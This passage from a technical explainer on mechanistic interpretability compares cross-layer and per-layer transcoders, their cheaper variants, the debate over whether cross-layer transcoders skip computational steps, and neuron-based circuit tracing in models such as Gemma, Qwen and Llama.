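The graphs contain information about errors that the other methods missed, but they don't yet make a usable error detector. To catch 95% of mistakes on GSM8K, the classifier would also flag about 80% of correct steps. The patterns that signaled an error also differed between tasks. Zhao and colleagues corrected some faulty reasoning by changing single features, but they describe the method as too computationally intensive for practical use.

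### Gemma Scope 2

The largest models with a full set of open transcoders belong to Google's Gemma 3 family. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, covers the base and chat-tuned versions of the models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Every layer of every model has transcoders with about 16,000 or 262,000 features. McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs only for the two smallest sizes, and they give the same limit in the model card for the 4B chat model.

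Even the PLTs are demanding on the 27B model. It has 62 layers, each 5,376 numbers wide, so a full set of the larger transcoders takes up about 350 GB, compared with about 22 GB for the smaller ones. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests the smaller ones for circuit work because they need fewer resources. The denser versions aim for 100 active features per layer, or 6,200 per token across the model, so a two-token prompt would exceed circuit-tracer's default limit of 7,500. The sparser versions aim for 10 per layer, or 620 per token.

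To train the CLTs, McDougall and colleagues split the decoders across many chips and made little use of data parallelism, which would have required the copies of a CLT to exchange gradients for all their weights after every training step.

DeepMind researchers had described an early version of their approach in the August 2025 report. Each chip held some of the features from every layer and kept a fixed number of the most active ones, so all the chips did the same amount of decoding. Some layers could still use more features than others, which is useful because the number of active features generally rises through the model and then drops sharply in the last few layers. But a strong feature on one chip could not displace a weak one on another, and the researchers were unsure how much this would harm large CLTs.

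McDougall and colleagues also saved time by starting each CLT from transcoders they had already trained on single layers. Joining these together produced many duplicate features, so they selected features layer by layer, from earliest to latest. Each time they selected a feature, they ruled out the features in later layers whose encoder vectors had the largest dot products with its decoder vector.

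Within each layer, they selected features from the start of the list. This worked because they had used Matryoshka training, which makes the first part of a feature list work as a smaller standalone dictionary. The combined network began with more active features than they wanted, so they gradually lowered the target over 50,000 training steps.

They report that this shortened training, but not by how much. They also show that decoder vectors stayed fairly similar to their starting values throughout training, and suggest that single-layer features are therefore a good approximation to what the larger network needs. That test used a crosscoder, a related network that reconstructs activations at several layers, rather than a CLT. The similarity could also mean that training missed a better solution further from the starting point.

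### Mixture-of-experts models

All the replications above used dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer is made up of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* includes a preliminary look at two mixture-of-experts models from the Qwen family, using graphs of individual neurons without transcoders. One model routes each token to 10 of 512 experts, and the other to 8 of 256.

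On 23 short prompts, a few experts accounted for most of the influence in each layer. The researchers measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 when all experts have equal influence and approaches 1 when a single expert has all of it. The average was 0.92, compared with the 0.62 it would have been if the eight active experts had shared the influence equally. After inspecting a handful of graphs by hand, the researchers suggest that these models may represent a feature as a combination of a few neurons in one expert. If so, a transcoder would still be useful for separating the concepts within an expert.

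### Adding attention to the graph

The research group OpenMOSS has extended the method to fill the gap left by frozen attention patterns by also replacing attention with sparse, interpretable units. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate these graphs for Qwen3 1.7B, including for the Dallas prompt. For each attention unit, the site lists the features that most influenced which position it attends to.

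This requires training a second set of sparse networks, one for the attention in each layer, and it adds nodes to every graph. Explaining an attention score is also harder than explaining a feature's activation. The score depends on two positions, the one that is looking for information (the query) and the one it might look at (the key). With normalization frozen, it is a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j u_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, v_j$$

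Here $u_i$ is what feature $i$ adds to the residual stream at the query position, $v_j$ is what feature $j$ adds at the key position, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that is fixed for a given attention head and pair of positions. If 1,000 features contribute at each position, a single score has a million terms, while the activation of a feature that reads from one of those positions has only 1,000. Each head also computes a score for every earlier position, so a full account of attention becomes impractical on long prompts unless the software keeps only the largest terms.

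## Cheaper replacements for cross-layer transcoders

The extra decoders in a CLT mainly shorten the paths through the graph. Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with a set of PLTs on their 18-layer research model, using 10 million features in both cases. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path length from input to output was 2.3 in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. On another prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", the graphs had the following scores.

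| | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, and path length can explain most of the gap in replacement scores. Completeness multiplies along a path (see the first section), which gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the PLTs. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match to the replacement scores is partly luck. Still, the CLT's higher replacement score seems to come mostly from shorter paths rather than much better reconstruction at each step.

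With equal numbers of features, this CLT has about five times as many weights as the PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two at equal training compute, and CLTs did better on some metrics and about as well on others, because they need far fewer features to reach the same performance.

In their August 2025 report, Lindsey and colleagues compared PLTs and CLTs with roughly the same number of weights on GPT-2 small, giving the PLTs 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs 32,768. The CLTs still had higher replacement scores on a set of 260 prompts, at least when no more than a few hundred features were active per token. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. But the report describes the PLTs as "not dramatically worse", so a group without the resources to train a CLT can still get useful graphs from PLTs.

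### Designs with fewer decoders

Several designs are meant to keep the benefit of cross-layer decoders with fewer weights. The table applies the formula from the cost section to a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B.

| Design | Decoder vectors per feature | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | one for each layer from its own to the last | 65 billion |
| CLT limited to five layers | up to five | 26 billion |
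| CLT with shared maps | one, plus a common map for each pair of layers | 11 billion |
| Incremental CLT | one, which features from earlier layers also use | 9 billion |
| PLTs with a bypass | one, plus a common bypass in each layer | 9 billion |
| PLTs | one | 9 billion |

**Skip transcoders**, mentioned in the previous section, are PLTs with a linear bypass. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, introduced them in this form:

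$$f(x) = W_{dec}\,\text{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}$$

$W_{skip}$ is a matrix that models the roughly linear part of the MLP's computation, leaving the features to model the rest. Substituting an ordinary transcoder into Pythia 160M, a small open model, raised its loss by 1.23%. A skip transcoder raised it by 0.73%, and its features were about as interpretable.

The bypass could also partly replace a CLT's extra decoders. If a feature in layer 3 adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream, the bypass in layer 4 reads the stream, including $v$, and adds $W_{skip}\,v$ to that layer's output. The feature therefore effectively has a decoder vector for layer 4, and similarly for later layers. In the table's example, the bypasses increase the number of weights by only about 1.5%.

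The benefit varies between tests. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that the bypass reduced reconstruction error but didn't improve replacement scores. They suspect that the bypass also carries forward errors from earlier layers. Everything the bypass carries counts when measuring reconstruction error, whereas the replacement score includes only the part that comes from features. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip PLTs did modestly better overall than ordinary PLTs but worse than CLTs.

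McDougall and colleagues had better results with Gemma 3, where a bypass improved reconstruction for both PLTs and CLTs. They also drew graphs on the 1B chat model, but for only one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N". With a bypass, fewer features accounted for a given share of the influence, and CLTs needed fewer than PLTs. This doesn't necessarily contradict the GPT-2 result, because a graph can concentrate its influence in a few features and still depend heavily on error nodes. A bypass adds so little overhead that it is worth trying on any new model, but the evidence doesn't support using one as a full substitute for cross-layer decoders.

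Training the whole replacement model to imitate the original's output did not help either. When Lindsey and colleagues tried this with skip PLTs on GPT-2, the difference between the two models' output probabilities (the KL divergence) fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

**Incremental CLTs** share decoders between layers. In an ordinary CLT, the features of layers 1, 2 and 3 each have their own decoder for writing to layer 3. In an incremental CLT, they all use layer 3's decoder:

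$$a^{\ell} = \sigma\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{dec}^{\ell} \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function. Each feature has an encoder and a decoder at every layer, and its activity at layer $\ell$ is the sum of the activations from its encoders up to that layer. At each layer, the program can add up the activations and then multiply by the decoder once, so it needs no more arithmetic than PLTs with the same number of features. It does need more memory for intermediate results, because it can't finish training on one layer and discard the results before starting the next.

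On GPT-2, incremental CLTs performed about as well as PLTs with a similar number of weights. With a bypass, they performed about as well as CLTs. This is the most promising result for any of the replacements, but Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating it.

They also tried giving each feature a single decoder vector for all later layers, with learned offsets and scaling factors for each target layer. This version had fewer weights than a CLT but didn't reduce the arithmetic in the same way, and it performed no better than the incremental design.

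**Limiting the range** of layers that a feature can write to would be a compromise between a PLT and a CLT. For the 405-billion-parameter example in the cost section, a limit of five layers would reduce the CLT from 31 trillion weights to about 3 trillion. Lindsey and colleagues list this as an open question, along with giving cross-layer decoders to only some of the features. No one seems to have published a test of such a limit on a CLT. *fmxcoders* (2026) mentions the closest precedent, a windowed crosscoder that confines each feature to a few adjacent layers.

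Ameisen and colleagues suggest another untested option, learning one linear map for each pair of layers and applying it to every feature. This would work well if features change in similar ways as they pass through the model, but badly if each feature needs its own outputs.

### A cheaper way to train a full CLT

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept all the decoders but changed how the CLT selects its active features. They trained a CLT with 32,768 features per layer on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. By the earlier formula, this CLT has about 94 billion weights, nearly 12 times as many as the language model. For each token, the method ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the top 360. Because this number is fixed, sparse decoding is simple to implement. Sparse decoding made each training step 2.9 times as fast on 128 GPUs.

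The graphs had an average replacement score of 0.62 and completeness of 0.90 on 100 prompts. The researchers released the weights, so there is now an evaluated open CLT for a model about three times the size of Gemma 2 2B. They say training cost kept them from going larger. Their baselines were all other kinds of CLT, so the results don't show how well PLTs would have done.

### The objection that CLTs skip steps

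Short paths are an advantage only if the original model takes equally few steps. Ameisen and colleagues raised this problem with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Their PLT graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read. But the PLT graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforced each other. The CLT graph can't show this interaction. If it also happens in the original model, the CLT graph is unfaithful, meaning it gets the right output by a different mechanism.

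In February 2026, critics of CLTs argued that the training objective actively rewards this. They built a two-layer model by hand to compute whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

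If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both neurons are zero. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

The sum $e+f+g+h$ reaches 2 only if both conditions hold, in which case $i = 1$; otherwise $i = 0$. The model therefore needs two steps, and the second depends entirely on the first.

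The critics trained a CLT on this model, and it reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. Four each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and the other four activated on cases where one of the conditions fails. A graph based on this CLT would run straight from the inputs to $i$ and leave out the intermediate results. PLTs trained on the same model recovered both steps.

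This happens because the sparsity penalty increases little when an active feature writes to more layers. The penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all the feature's decoder vectors, and joining 16 equally long vectors gives a vector only four times as long as each one. The tanh in the penalty reduces the difference further. Activating a separate feature in each of the 16 layers would incur about 16 times the penalty of activating one.

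A lookup table is easy to learn with only 16 possible inputs, but real language is far more varied, so the critics also examined language models. On GPT-2 small, their CLT had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. In CLT graphs of Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contribution to the output came from the first two layers, whereas in PLT graphs the contribution built up steadily with depth.

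The critics also studied how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software license, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The PLT graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. When the critics suppressed these features, the model wrote "selling" instead, and the features worked similarly on a license the critics had made up. The CLT graph had no such features and mostly connected the output to features for individual tokens. The PLT graph suggests that the model applies general grammar along with some memorization, while the CLT graph suggests pure memorization. The intervention supports the PLT graph on this point, but nobody knows the model's full mechanism.

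Other results complicate the argument. In Google DeepMind's CLTs, the number of active features generally rose with depth until the last few layers. Zhuo and colleagues found that the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, which are hardest to reconstruct, had the most active features, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16. But layer 3 had 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer had only 0.9. They attribute the early surplus to features being able to write to later layers with little penalty. Their selection rule may also contribute, because it ranks features by activation times total decoder length, which favors features that write to many layers.

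The Dallas example from the first section shows that a CLT can preserve an intermediate step, because the graph included Texas and interventions on Haiku confirmed its role. But the graph's shortcut from Dallas to Austin may partly reflect the CLT skipping a step, and not only a memorized association.

### Replies to the objection

One commenter asked the critics to find inputs where the CLT gives the wrong output, such as values other than 1 and −1 in the toy model, and to check whether PLTs do better there. The commenter's view was that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The critics liked the test but considered faithfulness a stricter requirement. For example, one program could multiply numbers by repeated addition and another by long multiplication. An explanation that confused the two would be wrong even though both programs always give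 the correct answer.

Another commenter pointed out that a single layer could solve the toy task, and suggested that the CLT had missed a feature in the license example. The critics replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solves the task, and that the penalty makes a CLT likely to miss this kind of feature. Their reply is convincing for the toy model, where the mechanism is known, but supporting it for language models would take more than one case study.

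The critics' preferred fix was to penalize the length of each decoder vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to 16 layers would be about 16 times the penalty for writing to one. A commenter who had tried something similar on Qwen3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers, and found the penalty harder to tune. Limiting the range of layers each feature can write to would prevent the longest jumps and reduce compute. It wouldn't fix the toy example, though, because the CLT in that example skips a step between adjacent layers.

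If a cheaper design is also more faithful, the case for training full CLTs on very large models is much weaker. Replacement scores can't show which design is more faithful, because skipping a real step shortens the path and can raise the score. A better test would be to find steps that appear only in the PLT graph, perturb them in the original model, and check whether the output changes as predicted. PLTs are not a perfect reference, since they can also reproduce an output by the wrong mechanism. For now, it makes sense to draw both graphs where both kinds of transcoder exist, and to run interventions where the graphs disagree.

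### Tracing neurons without a transcoder

Using the model's own neurons as the nodes of the graph requires no training and leaves no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues included neurons as a baseline, but set those below a chosen activation threshold to zero, since strongly active neurons are easier to interpret. Both CLTs and PLTs did substantially better than this baseline.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that this baseline changes more than it needs to, and that a fairer comparison would keep all the neurons and apply the same tracing method to them. The researchers, all at the AI research lab Transluce, developed such a method and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B.

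They made two changes to earlier neuron-based methods. An MLP computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them together to produce its output. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of that output, and switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced a method that needed ten backward passes with one that needs a single pass. It freezes attention, normalization and part of each neuron's nonlinearity, and then scores each neuron as

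$$\text{score}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for one output over another and $\Delta v$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between two contrasting prompts.

The main test was subject–verb agreement, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". The researchers kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Circuits made with sparse autoencoders are about as compact, but the researchers didn't compare against CLTs on this test. Preserving a little over 80% of the preference took about 100,000 connections (edges), far too many for a person to read.

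They also traced the Dallas question in the chat-tuned version of the model. The method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked 23 of them with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups similar to those in Anthropic's graph of Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases.

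Some of the neurons did not fit their groups well. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". The researchers also selected 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, so they could have favored neurons that matched the structure they expected. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the full circuits are too large to interpret easily, and have since developed an automated system for grouping and describing the neurons.

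They report supporting results for Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters. The neuron graphs of Qwen models in the previous section come from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, whose subtitle is "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". If that is also true of larger models, transcoders may add less than the resources they require would suggest, and any new transcoder should have to outperform a good neuron baseline.

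### Sparse connections

CLTs limit how many features are active, but each feature can still receive small inputs from many others. A sparsely connected CLT also learns which pairs of features may interact and removes the other connections. This could make graphs much simpler, but training has to account for every possible pair. The CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features per layer has about 19 billion weights, but over 500 billion pairs of features in different layers. In an early experiment on Pythia 70M, which has only six layers, a typical feature kept about 100 connections. Reconstruction was poor, and many features never became active, though this also happened without the limit on connections.

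Another approach is to train the language model itself with most of its weights set to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that this produces small circuits whose parts often match natural concepts, but that making the weights sparser reduces the model's capability. The approach also requires training a new model, whereas a CLT can explain an existing one. The post announcing the paper includes preliminary work on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, but the main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.
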